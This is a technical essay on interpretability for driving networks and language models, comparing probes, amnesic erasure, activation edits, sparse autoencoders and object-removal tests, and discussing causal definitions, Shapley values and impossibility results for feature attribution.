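Amnesic probing turns the probe into an intervention by deleting the information it found and running the rest of the network. For a single probe direction v, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, give the projection

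h′ = h − (hᵀv / ‖v‖²) v,

which removes the part of the activation vector h that lies along v. One projection is seldom enough. Suppose two hidden units both store the gap to the car ahead, the planner uses only the first, and their current values are (4, 4). A probe that happens to rely on the second unit has the direction (0, 1), and erasing it gives (4, 0). The plan stays the same, and an engineer would wrongly conclude that the planner ignores the gap. A new probe would then find the first unit, and erasing that as well gives (0, 0).

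Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore repeated the procedure until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. They applied it to BERT, a text network trained to fill in missing words, and measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions. Before any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because the words were visible in this experiment.

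| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
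| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Erasing coarse part of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by fewer than 5, which is good evidence that BERT uses this information. A probe also detects phrase boundaries far more accurately than chance, but erasing them slightly improved BERT's word predictions.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with importance to the task. The rank correlation was only about 0.09, but six properties are far too few to rule out a substantial correlation. The table also shows why the random control is necessary, because the damage follows the number of erased directions almost exactly. For grammatical dependency, the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions instead did nearly as much harm.

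Erasing a property can also remove information correlated with it, which would matter in a driving network. In dense traffic, the gap to the car ahead correlates with the ego vehicle's speed, so if the plan changes after the gap is erased, the loss of speed information may be the cause. Elazar and colleagues tested for such losses by giving the network the erased property back as an extra input and retraining the later layers. Accuracy recovered fully or almost fully for every property except grammatical dependency. They concede that this does not prove the erasure removed only the intended property, because the retrained layers may use the extra input to make up for unrelated losses. Bartoszcze and colleagues similarly warn that if a network stores more features than it has dimensions, the features must overlap, so editing one will disturb others.

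If removing information has no effect, the network may still use that information. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers, which are not linear, may be able to read what remains. The network may also have used the information in an earlier layer, which is how Elazar and colleagues explain their null result for phrase boundaries. That result applied only to one layer and one task. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its training, erasing information about where phrases end lowered its score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random erasure.

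### Probes and removals on the same driving policies

Jeon and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison by applying probes, vehicle removals and activation edits to the same driving networks. They trained one policy by behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded drivers, and another by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Both used scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, excluding those with traffic lights or overpasses. For some tests they added SMART, a network that forecasts the paths of many vehicles, and treated one of those vehicles as the ego vehicle.

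The probe divides the 100 by 100 metre area around the ego vehicle into an 8 by 8 grid and predicts which cell another vehicle will occupy one to four seconds later. The table gives its gain in F1 over a probe on the raw input. The collision rates come from simulated driving in scenes that were not in the policies' training data.

| Policy and training scenes | Gain at 1 s | Gain at 2 s | Gain at 3 s | Gain at 4 s | Vehicle collisions |
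|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, 100 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 18.3% |
| Behaviour cloning, 80,000 | 0.061 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 7.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, 100 | 0.049 | 0.054 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 9.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, 10,000 | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.006 | −0.008 | 2.3% |

For the safest policy in the table, a probe on the activations predicts four seconds ahead no better than a probe on the raw input. As this reinforcement-learning policy trained on more scenes, its collisions fell by three quarters and the probe's long-range advantage disappeared. Ranking the policies by how well a probe predicts the distant future would put the safest one last. Jeon and colleagues suspect that policies trained by driving among copies of themselves move more predictably, so part of the decline may come from a stronger raw-input baseline.

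The absolute scores are also low, and for behaviour cloning the probe's F1 stays below 10%. This is surprising because a linear classifier given a car's current coordinates can identify its current cell without error, and many cars stay in the same cell for a second. If the published list of inputs is complete, the reason may be that the network receives each surrounding vehicle's speed, size, goal and collision state but not its current position. The score also weights rare cells as heavily as common ones. When a probe is this weak, its failure to decode something is poor evidence that the network lacks that information.

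The first of three main findings concerns distance. For each vehicle, Jeon and colleagues measured how much more probability the network probe gave to the correct cell than the raw-input probe did, and compared this difference with how far away the vehicle would be a second later. With 100 training scenes, the two were barely related. With 10,000 or more, the network probe's advantage was clearly larger for vehicles that would be close. Among close vehicles, however, the advantage did not distinguish those that were still approaching. More training data apparently helps the networks discount distant traffic but not identify which nearby vehicles are dangerous.

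Jeon and colleagues then removed vehicles at random from 10,000 validation scenes. When all other vehicles were removed, the ego vehicle left the road more often and made less progress towards its goal, although an empty road should be easier. This harm shrank as the training set grew, so the probes and removals agree about the effect of scale. The researchers infer that the policies rely spuriously on other vehicles. But empty roads are rare in the Waymo data, so a policy might drive badly on them simply because they are unfamiliar. Removing only the distant vehicles would leave an ordinary scene and directly test whether the cars that the probe decodes poorly affect the plan.

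To explain the harm, they used a probe for the ego vehicle's own future position in the worst-affected scenes. In their example, the decoded plan collapsed when the ego vehicle was alone, and they suggest that this caused the failure. But the plan collapsed after the ego vehicle crashed at about step 40, so in this example the crash may have caused the collapse.

### The last second before a crash

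The third finding comes from simulated crashes. For each grid cell, Jeon and colleagues compared the probe's average probability shortly before a crash, w, with its average over whole episodes, a, and plotted (w − a)/a. If a cell normally gets 0.02 and rises to 0.05, its value is 1.5. For the behaviour-cloning policy, the map was faint and diffuse 40, 30 and 20 steps before the crash. A strong signal appeared next to the ego vehicle only in the last 10 steps (one second). A car at 54 km/h needs about two seconds to stop with hard braking, so a network that detected the other car only then would be too late to stop. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern in far fewer crashes.

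Averaging alone could produce much of this pattern. Cars that close in at 10 m/s are 40 metres away four seconds before impact, scattered over many cells ahead, behind and to the sides. In the last second they are all within 10 metres, in or next to the four cells around the ego vehicle. The average map would therefore look diffuse early and concentrated late even if the network tracked every car correctly. Following the probability that the probe gives to each colliding car's true future cell would be more informative. The analysis would also need near misses with the same geometry, because a signal that appears in the last second before a crash may appear just as late when the policy brakes in time.

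### Editing the predicted position of a car

The activation edit is the part of the study that goes beyond correlation. Jeon and colleagues took the early-layer activations g of one surrounding vehicle o and pushed them towards a chosen future cell l:

g′ₒ = gₒ + (α/|S|) Σₛ wₗˢ.

Here wₗˢ is the probe's weight vector for cell l at time step s, S is the set of time steps, and α sets the strength of the edit. The activations of all other vehicles stay the same. The rest of the network then runs on the edited activations, and a second probe decodes the ego vehicle's plan from a later layer.

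In "adaptiveness" cases, the edit gives the ego vehicle a reason to change its plan, such as another car in its path. In "recovery" cases, the edit replaces a wrong prediction about the other car with the correct one. The table shows how often the decoded plan changed as intended.

| Network | Adaptiveness | Recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 (61%) |
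| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 (63%) |

Editing one car's activations affected the part of the network that describes the ego vehicle, which shows that information passed between them. A probe alone can't show this. But the edited plan was never driven. The two policies output only their next action, so the four-second plan exists only as a probe's reading of the activations. As with any probe, the layers that choose the action may not use what it reads. Jeon and colleagues claim only that correct predictions reduce collisions "in the internal representations".

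Measuring how an activation edit changes the action would take little extra work. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes such a test for models that move objects. The test holds the physical scene fixed, shifts only the activations that the action-producing part of the model receives, and reruns that part to get the new action. An engineer could do the same with the driving policies and run the resulting action in the simulator. SMART outputs a path, so an engineer could compare its forecasts before and after the edit without a simulator.

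There is also no count of how often the decoded plan changes after an edit that should not matter. This count is important because the ego vehicle sits at the centre of the grid, where four cells meet, so a path straight ahead runs along a cell boundary and a tiny sideways shift can move it into another column. A change of speed, however, shows only once it adds up to several metres. This difference may partly explain why the behaviour cloning network changed its route in 20 of 23 cases but sped up in only 4 of 15, although the other two networks did not share the pattern.

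Adding a random vector of the same length as the edit would measure this sensitivity. In 128 dimensions, the vector would be nearly perpendicular to any particular probe direction, so it would disturb the activations without specifying a position for the car. If random edits changed the decoded plan in 10 of the 59 behaviour-cloning cases, the 36 changes from the original edit would be strong evidence, but if they changed it in 30, the difference could be chance. This control can overturn a result, as it did for the Sudoku and maze networks in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*.

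A different control is to push the car towards a randomly chosen cell, which tests whether the content of the edit matters. Jeon and colleagues show a few examples but give no counts. In some, the plan did not change, which supports their interpretation. In another, it became a zigzag, which suggests that some edits damage the activations. A third useful comparison would be to move a car that is far from the ego vehicle's route, because a good planner should not change its plan in response.

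### Edits with a visible result

Three other studies edited activations and observed the network's own output. *Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) changed the forecasts of networks that predict how road users will move. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) changed what small vision-language models wrote about a road scene. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) changed which path a planner chose.

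| Study | What they decoded | What they edited | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taş and Wagner | Speed, acceleration, direction, type of road user | Added a vector, e.g. from low to high speed | Forecast speed rose or fell almost in proportion |
| Theodoridis and colleagues | Presence, number, side and orientation of objects | Added the probe direction | Written description usually changed, except for orientation |
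| Motzkus and Bernhard | Learned features, labelled from example scenes | Set three features to zero | Planner chose more cautious paths |

Taş and Wagner report the closest link between activations and output. On the Waymo data, a probe identified a road user's speed class with 94.5% accuracy. To change the speed, they edited the activations along the main direction of difference between slow and fast road users, rather than using the probe's weights. The strength of the edit had a correlation of 0.988 with the relative change in forecast speed. Past speed is part of the input, so the probe's high accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The edit shows that the forecast depends on this part of the activations.

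The evidence that the forecast depends on speed in particular is weaker. The vectors for speed and acceleration are only 11.5 degrees apart, and the vector from pedestrian to vehicle is within 11 degrees of both, so the three edits are nearly the same. Taş and Wagner expected this overlap, since vehicles are faster than pedestrians, but it means that a successful edit cannot show which of the three properties the network uses. The vector from left turns to right turns is at 123 degrees to the speed vector, so an edit that steers a forecast to the right also moves the activations partly toward lower speed.

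They also argue that better probes produce better edits, because a network trained on another dataset had lower probe accuracy (75.3%) and a less regular response. Comparing two networks trained on different data can hardly establish that. In a practical test, they halved the future speeds in the validation data. Using the edit to slow the forecasts then reduced the average error from 3.27 to 1.17 metres. Halving the length of the forecast paths would presumably also have reduced the error, without editing the activations.

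Theodoridis and colleagues used better-controlled scenes from the CARLA simulator. The images in each set differed in only one detail, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which of a truck's indicators was flashing, so a probe trained on them could not rely on the background. The pedestrian probes were also 82 to 98% accurate on real photos from nuScenes. The researchers then added the probe directions to the activations of six models while the models described an image. Pedestrians disappeared from the descriptions in 94 to 100% of the usable cases.

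The criterion was generous, since a case counted as a success if any of five edit strengths produced the intended change and left the rest of the description accurate. A random direction would be unlikely to remove a pedestrian from an otherwise accurate description, so the lack of a random-direction control matters less here than with a coarse grid. A larger concern is that a direction that removes a pedestrian from a sentence may leave a planned path unchanged, since Alpamayo's path often fails to follow its written reasoning.

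### Features that nobody chose in advance

A probe can find only the concepts that an engineer chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, learns a dictionary D of directions so that each activation vector x is approximately Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and researchers try to work out its meaning afterwards from the scenes in which it is most active.

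Motzkus and Bernhard trained sparse autoencoders on GTRS and iPad, two planners that score many candidate paths and choose the best. They placed the autoencoder just before the scoring step, where little remaining processing could bypass it. In GTRS, some groups of features responded to cars ahead, and others to lane markings or straight roads. In one scene, a feature for yellow markings at left turns was highly active but counted against the chosen path, which went straight. The most active features in that scene differed considerably from the most influential ones, so the information encoded most strongly was not always what the planner used most. However, Motzkus and Bernhard measured influence in that scene with a form of saliency, not by editing activations.

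The edit set three features to zero in every scene. The overall driving score, which combines safety, rule compliance and progress, rose from 0.496 to 0.593. The planner had scored 0.524 without the autoencoder, so the edit more than made up for the drop caused by inserting it. The planner stayed in the drivable area more often but made less progress.

This is the only activation edit here that changed a planner's chosen path and measured the result with a driving benchmark. It shows that the three features matter, but not that they encoded a specific mistake. Motzkus and Bernhard selected one feature because it had a negative influence on several scores and the other two because they correlated with it. They did not say what any of the three represents, and they did not zero three other features for comparison. If removing almost any influential feature made the planner more cautious, and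 caution raises most parts of the score, zeroing many other sets of three might have raised the score as much.

They also found that features for a car ahead influenced the planner's score for obeying traffic lights. They suspect the planner learned this correlation because cars often queue at lights. Inpainting could test this by removing the car ahead from the images. If the traffic-light score changes while the light stays the same, the score does depend on the car, and that dependence is almost certainly spurious.

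### Four combinations of encoding and use

Information in a network falls into one of four cases, depending on whether a probe can read it and whether it affects the output. Speed in the forecasting networks and the presence of a pedestrian in the vision-language models are the clearest examples of information that is both encoded and used, though the outputs they affect are only forecasts and text. The predicted positions in Jeon and colleagues' networks probably belong in this group too, but that depends on whether the decoded plan matches the one actually driven.

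It is harder to show that a model encodes information without using it, because the evidence is an edit that had no effect. One candidate is the number of pedestrians in DriveFusionQA, a small model fine-tuned for driving. A probe could read the number, but steering along the probe direction changed it in only 3 of 38 descriptions. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have weakened the number's influence on the text. But when they asked the model directly how many pedestrians were ahead, it answered correctly 83% of the time at close range, compared with 20% for guessing. The model must use the number to answer that question, so the edit more likely failed because it was flawed, or because the model tends to write vague descriptions, than because the model doesn't use the number.

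An edit can also fail because it never reaches the relevant computation. Prasad and colleagues found that their software applied the changed attention weights in Alpamayo-R1 only during the passes that generate the path. The passes that write the text used a different routine, which did not apply the change. The edit therefore could not have affected the text, so the unchanged text does not show that the text is insensitive to attention.

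The direction in which a bicycle is moving is a better candidate for information that is encoded but not used. At five metres, probes on the last token identified it with 75 to 87% accuracy, while the models' answers were right only 38 to 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Steering along the probe direction did not work either. But answer accuracy alone cannot show whether a network uses encoded information, because that information can affect a model's text even when its answers are wrong. InternVL3.5 named the truck's flashing indicator at chance level, although a probe identified it with 99.9% accuracy, and adding the probe direction still changed the indicator in 26 of 31 descriptions.

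In the third case, something affects the output but no probe has decoded it. The three features in GTRS fit for now, because zeroing them changes the path and nobody knows what they represent. The silent cases in Alpamayo 1 look similar, though there the information probably took a route that was not measured. Jeon and colleagues' behaviour-cloning policy may be a third example, since removing the other vehicles clearly changed how it drove, but the probe for those vehicles scored below 10%. In all three, the failure to decode reflects the limits of the search so far more than the network itself, and using a better probe or probing another layer could move the finding into the first case.

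The image from iPad's rear camera is the best example of information that a planner neither encodes nor uses. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed it, the autoencoder's features did not change, and they measured no gradient from the planner's prediction back to that camera. The internal measurement, the gradient and the removal agree. The finding applies to the scenes in their data, and they suspect that planners trained on the same dataset may share the fault. The obvious test would be a scene in which a vehicle approaches fast from behind.

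## Whether a disagreement should be settled in favour of the intervention

Suppose an attention map highlights a parked van, but deleting the van leaves the planned path unchanged. Most comparisons in this field would count the map as wrong because they treat the removal as ground truth. If the plan depends on the van, it would be different without the van. Deleting the van tests this directly, while a saliency score or a probe's accuracy is only indirect evidence. But this argument assumes a perfect removal, and real removals fall short in several ways.

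### The interventionist account of causation

Removal tests rely on the idea that X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories that share this idea. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made it precise with systems of equations in which each variable is a function of its direct causes. Setting X to a value x, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged.

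Setting a variable is different from observing it. A falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure causes both, but moving the needle by hand doesn't cause a storm. Training a linear probe is like watching the barometer, because the engineer observes the activations without changing them.

The philosopher James Woodward sets conditions for what counts as an intervention on X with respect to Y. The intervention alone must determine X, and it must leave Y's other causes unchanged. Neither the intervention nor anything that causes it may affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Giving patients a drug can break this last condition, because they may recover through a placebo effect even if the drug does nothing. Painting a grey rectangle over a car can break it too, if the planner brakes for the rectangle. Removing a lorry that hides a pedestrian is a fat-hand intervention, a type described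 by Atrey and colleagues, because it also changes another cause of the plan, the pedestrian's visibility.

Driving networks suit this account unusually well. An engineer can run the same frozen network on the same scene with and without a car, whereas a doctor can't treat and not treat the same patient on the same day. The causal effect of changing X from x′ to x is then

Y(do x, B) − Y(do x′, B),

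where B stands for the values of all the other causes of Y. A removal effect is therefore always relative to the rest of the scene.

### When two causes are each enough

The toy planner shows how much can depend on B. Suppose it has a second rule that sets the speed to 0 when a red light is visible, and it is waiting at a red light with a car 3 metres ahead.

| Removed | Planned speed (m/s) | Removal effect (m/s) |
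|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – |
| Car | 0 | 0 |
| Red light | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 15 | +15 |

Without the red light, removing the same car added 15 m/s. Both results are correct, because the backgrounds differ. But an engineer who only removed one object at a time would conclude that the vehicle is standing still for no reason.

Lawyers know this as a weakness of the "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a forest that burns down after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, when either would have been enough. His definition of an actual cause has three conditions:

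1. The cause and the effect both occurred.
2. Changing the cause would have prevented the effect, with some set of other variables (possibly none) frozen at their actual values.
3. The cause is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the other two conditions.

Halpern counts the lightning and the match together as a cause, but not either one alone, and calls each of them part of a cause. In the same way, the car and the red light together cause the toy planner to stop.

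Earlier definitions are broader. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*, and later *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), let us suppose that the other sufficient cause was absent, although it was present, so each counts as a cause on its own. Testing each car alone on an otherwise empty road, as in the T-junction example, follows similar logic. Halpern concedes that he knows no convincing way to show that one definition is right, only that it is useful. The difference hardly matters to an engineer, because the car and the light belong in the explanation under all of these definitions, and removing one object at a time misses both.

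The natural reply is to remove sets of objects as well. A scene with 15 objects has 105 pairs, 455 triples and 32,767 non-empty sets, so testing every set is rarely practical. A search based on the minimality condition needs only 16 edited scenes. The engineer removes all the objects and, if the plan changes, puts them back one at a time, taking an object out again whenever its return restores the original plan. In simple cases like the toy planner, the objects still missing at the end are a minimal set whose joint removal changes the plan.

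However, it finds only one such set, and it starts from an empty road, on which Jeon and colleagues' policies drove badly. Starting with only the objects that a saliency map marks would keep the scene closer to normal. It would be sensible to use the map to choose candidate objects and removals to test them.

Even removing sets of objects sometimes gives an incomplete answer. Suppose the planner checks the gap first and, if the car is too close, stops without checking the light. Removing the car makes the planner check the light, and the vehicle still doesn't move. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes the same pattern, called preemption, in a loan application. The lender refuses the applicant because of her gender before checking her credit. Her credit is also bad, so changing either fact alone would not have got her the loan.

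Halpern's definition handles this case by freezing a variable inside the process. If the light check stays in its actual state, "not carried out", removing the car lets the vehicle drive, so the car caused the stop and the light did not. In a neural network, an engineer could record the activations that represent the light check in the original scene and copy them into the run without the car. The engineer would need to know where in the network the check happens, which a probe might help to find. Internal evidence can therefore correct a removal result, as well as be corrected by one. But the conclusion also depends on which variables the engineer chooses to freeze. Halpern and Pearl accept this openly, since they define causation only relative to a particular causal model.

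### Shapley values as a compromise

Shapley values give some credit to both the car and the red light without requiring the engineer to choose between definitions. As at the crosswalk, the cues split their joint effect equally, so each gets 7.5 m/s. But planners that combine the cues quite differently can produce the same scores.

| How the cues work | Remove car | Remove light | Remove both | Shapley value of each |
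|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one stops the vehicle | 0 | 0 | +15 | 7.5 |
| Each lowers the speed by 7.5 | +7.5 | +7.5 | +15 | 7.5 |
| Only both together stop it | +15 | +15 | +15 | 7.5 |

Only the removal columns distinguish the three planners.

The scores also depend on how the engineer counts the cues. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, 2020) consider a model with features A and B and an exact copy of B. Counting the copy as a separate feature changes the scores of both A and B, although the model's predictions on real data are the same. Many junctions have two signal heads showing the same red light. If the engineer counts them as one object, the car's score is 7.5 m/s. If they count as two, each of the three cues gets 5 m/s, so the car's score falls by a third and the lights' total rises to 10 m/s.

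An engineer must also decide which values replace the hidden features, a choice that Kumar and colleagues call a catch-22. If the values are typical given the visible features, a feature that has no effect on the output can still get credit. In dense traffic, for instance, the distance to a car in the next lane helps to predict the gap ahead, so the next-lane car would get a score even though the toy planner ignores it. If the values are chosen without regard to the visible features, a feature with no effect gets no credit, but the network has to process combinations that never occur on a road.

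A Shapley value can also be large when an object makes no difference in the actual scene. Suppose a planner drives at 10 m/s if the light is green and no pedestrian is on the crossing, and otherwise stands still. With both a green light and a pedestrian in view, it waits. Removing the pedestrian adds 10 m/s, and removing the light changes nothing. The Shapley values are −5 for the pedestrian and +5 for the light, so the two look equally important. The light does make the planner drive when the crossing is clear, but the pedestrian alone guarantees that the vehicle waits. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the output. The paper proves that irrelevant features can even score higher than relevant ones in functions of yes-or-no features, such as a list of objects that are each present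 or absent.

Shapley values are a reasonable way to summarise the effects of removing objects in one number per object. They are not a better ground truth than the individual removal results, because they are calculated from those results and don't retain enough information to recover them.

### What takes the object's place

Removing an object means replacing it with something, even if only empty road. Some philosophers hold that every causal claim contains a contrast of this kind, in the form "c rather than c* caused e rather than e*". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* gives the example of Suzy, who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic. Stealing the cake rather than leaving empty-handed made her ill, but stealing it rather than paying for it did not.

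The car's effect on the toy planner also depends on what the scene is compared with. With no red light and a gap of 25 metres, the planner's speed is 5 m/s lower than on an empty road but 5 m/s higher than with a gap of 15 metres. Guo and colleagues define removal as replacing a road user's internal description with either a null token, which compares the road user with nobody, or the average description, which compares it with a typical road user. Replacing an ordinary car's description with the average may therefore change almost nothing, even if the planner brakes hard for that car.

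Covering a car with a grey patch and inpainting road over it are different interventions, so their effects can differ without either measurement being wrong. That is a good reason to name the replacement when reporting a removal effect, but it doesn't make the choice arbitrary. "The planner slowed down because of the car" contrasts the car with open road, so inpainting or deleting the car's list entry fits that claim, and a grey patch does not. Results that depend on the inpainting tool would still be suspect. Panda and colleagues maintain an open-source inpainting pipeline alongside Gemini, and running both on the same scenes would show how much the rankings depend on the tool.

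Some dependences appear only when an engineer changes an object instead of removing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!", and the soldiers advance because they obey the higher rank. Similarly, suppose a planner gives a police officer's signal priority over a traffic light, and both signal stop. Removing either one leaves the vehicle stopped, and removing both lets it drive, so removals cannot distinguish the officer's role from the light's. Changing the officer's signal to "go" makes the vehicle drive, whereas turning the light green has no effect. A saliency map that marked only the officer would be right, but removals could not confirm it.

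Even a well-chosen replacement can produce an out-of-distribution input. Kumar and colleagues describe a model whose third feature is the product of the first two, so changing any one of them alone gives an impossible combination. An object list that included the gap, the closing speed and the time to collision would have this problem. A 20-metre gap closing at 5 m/s leaves 4 seconds to collision. If a researcher moves the car to 40 metres without updating the time, the network's response shows how it extrapolates to a scene that cannot exist. Kumar and colleagues also cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated illegally on ordinary data but looked fair on the strange inputs an explanation method gave them.

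This objection applies to several saliency methods too. Integrated gradients require running the network on blends of the real image and the baseline, and Shapley values require scenes with most of the objects missing. Plain gradients and attention weights come from the unedited scene, so they give no direct evidence about how the network would behave without the object. The best way to defend a removal result is to compare it with a placebo edit, such as repainting an equally large patch of empty road. If the placebo moves the path by 0.3 metres and removing a car moves it by 0.4, most of the car's apparent effect could come from the editing.

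### Noise, later consequences and faulty reliance

A measured removal effect close to zero only sets an upper limit on the true effect. Suppose the change in planned speed after a removal varies between paired random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 m/s. The mean over 16 pairs then has a standard error of 0.8/√16 = 0.2 m/s and a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.4 m/s. If the measured mean is 0.1 m/s, the true effect could still be as large as 0.5 m/s. An effect of at most that size would contradict a map that ranked the object as the main reason for an emergency stop, but not one that gave it a small score.

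Averaging over more runs would reduce both the instability of Alpamayo 1's rankings across seeds and PlanT 2.0's noise floor of 2.0 m/s. Testing more objects also makes a false alarm more likely. A threshold at the 99th percentile of the noise lets through one irrelevant object in a hundred. In a scene with 15 irrelevant objects, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%, if the errors are independent.

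Most removal tests also compare two plans made at a single moment, whereas a real drive involves feedback. Suppose the toy planner is following a car at 10 m/s with a gap of 25 metres, and a billboard lowers its chosen speed by 0.5 m/s. A single-step test would measure an effect of 0.5 m/s. On a road lined with such billboards, however, the gap would grow to 26 metres and the planner would choose 10 m/s again, so the lasting effect would be one extra metre of distance and no loss of speed. Small effects can also accumulate if the network doesn't correct them. A sideways drift of 0.1 m/s barely shows in one plan, but left uncorrected it puts the car a metre off its line after 10 seconds.

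Recorded traffic is also a problem because other road users can't react when an object is removed. If a researcher deletes a cyclist from a recording, a car that swerved around the cyclist still swerves. To find out how an object affects the whole drive, an engineer has to remove it in a simulator where other road users can respond. This intervention measures something different from a saliency map computed for one frame. After a few seconds, the drives with and without the object may also have diverged so much that it is hard to tell which moment made the difference.

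A removal effect also does not show whether the network ought to respond to the object. Guo and colleagues cite work by de Haan and colleagues, who found that networks trained by imitation can learn to rely on a brake-indicator light, which comes on as a result of braking and is not a reason to brake. Removing the light would change the plan and correctly show that the network depends on it, but that dependence is a fault. The size of an effect does not distinguish good reliance from bad either. For the 360 objects whose removal moved Alpamayo 1's path by more than about half a metre, Panda and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.03 between the size of the shift and the change in trajectory error.

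Standard accuracy scores cannot show whether an object should matter to a driving network. When Guo and colleagues masked the road users they had flagged as spurious in SparseDrive, the usual measures of distance from the recorded path changed by less than 0.1 metres. An engineer therefore needs an outside standard, such as CADET's physical estimate of whether an object could matter. But saliency maps and probes need the same standard, so this need is no reason to prefer them to removals.

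### What a gradient can show that a removal cannot

In some disagreements, both methods are right because they answer different questions. For example, on a road with no traffic lights, the toy planner and a faulty one both drive at 10 m/s when the gap is 25 metres and at 15 m/s when it is 35 metres or more. But between 20 and 27 metres, the faulty planner's speed rises by 0.5 m/s for every metre the gap shrinks.

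| | Sound planner | Faulty planner |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at a gap of 25 m (m/s) | 10 | 10 |
| Removal effect (m/s) | +5 | +5 |
| Gradient at 25 m (m/s per metre) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Speed at a gap of 20 m (m/s) | 7.5 | 12.5 |

Removing the car ahead gives the same result for both planners, but the gradient reveals the fault. To learn how a planner would respond if that car were slightly closer, an engineer should either use the gradient or intervene by moving the car instead of removing it.

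Attention weights have a legitimate use of their own. *Attention Is Not Relevance* defines an object's contribution in an attention layer as the information that flows from it, not as its effect on the output. Low precision against removals therefore shows that people should not use the weights as a list of causes, but not that the weights misdescribe the flow of information. The run that produces the plan also produces the attention weights, whereas removing 15 objects one by one takes 15 more runs. A system that has to decide within milliseconds which objects to track most carefully may have to use attention weights even though they are less accurate.

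A probe even more clearly tests something different from an intervention, namely whether the network encodes a piece of information. If a probe predicts the distance to a cyclist far better than its controls do, the effect of removing the cyclist, whatever its size, cannot show that the network fails to encode that distance.

### What the impossibility results imply

Mathematical results seem to favour interventions more decisively. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that, for model classes as rich as neural networks, attribution methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients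 and the Shapley-based method SHAP have both properties.

The sound planner and the faulty planner show how this can happen. With a baseline of 35 metres, the car's integrated-gradients score is 10 − 15 = −5 for both planners, because completeness fixes the score of a single input. The Shapley value with the same baseline is also −5. An engineer therefore cannot use either score to predict whether a planner would slow down or speed up if the gap shrank to 20 metres. Running the network with the car at 20 metres answers the question directly. Repeated runs can answer any precisely stated question, but testing more changes takes more computation.

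The theorem shows what can happen but not how often it does. Trained planners may be much better behaved than the worst functions in their class, and integrated gradients came close to object occlusion on one of Zhang and colleagues' three driving models. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, Grad-CAM or attention weights, because they are not complete. Where the network is smooth, a gradient reliably predicts the effect of a small enough change.

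Single removals aren't complete either, as the two zeros in the red-light scene show, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. But they share the same weakness, since removing the car also gave the same result for both planners. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves a related theorem about counterfactual explanations, which are altered inputs that change a model's decision. If the model could be any continuous function, such an input is uninformative about the model unless the model is guaranteed to be stable around that input or the original one. A removal compares two scenes, and applying its result to any other scene requires an assumption about how smoothly the network behaves between scenes.

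*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns features that carry nearly the same information. Equally accurate models may rely on different ones, so no ranking can be faithful to each model, order every pair of features, and stay the same across models. Suppose one training run produces a planner that brakes for brake lights, and another produces one that brakes for the shrinking gap. Faithful removal rankings will put the two cues in opposite orders. Each ranking correctly describes its own network, but an engineer has to repeat the removals after retraining, even if the new planner drives just as well.

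### When to trust the removal

Together, these objections narrow the claim that a removal can settle, but they don't give a saliency map or a probe equal authority over it. An engineer should trust a removal over a conflicting map or probe if it meets these conditions:

- The disagreement is about whether the plan would change without the object, not about small movements, the flow of information or what the activations encode.
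- The replacement fits the claim, and an equally large edit to an irrelevant part of the scene has a much smaller effect.
- The measurement is precise enough to separate an effect that matters for driving from noise.
- The result survives small changes to the scene, such as moving the object by half a metre or using another inpainting tool.
- If the removal had no effect, the engineer has also removed the object together with other objects that could produce the same action.

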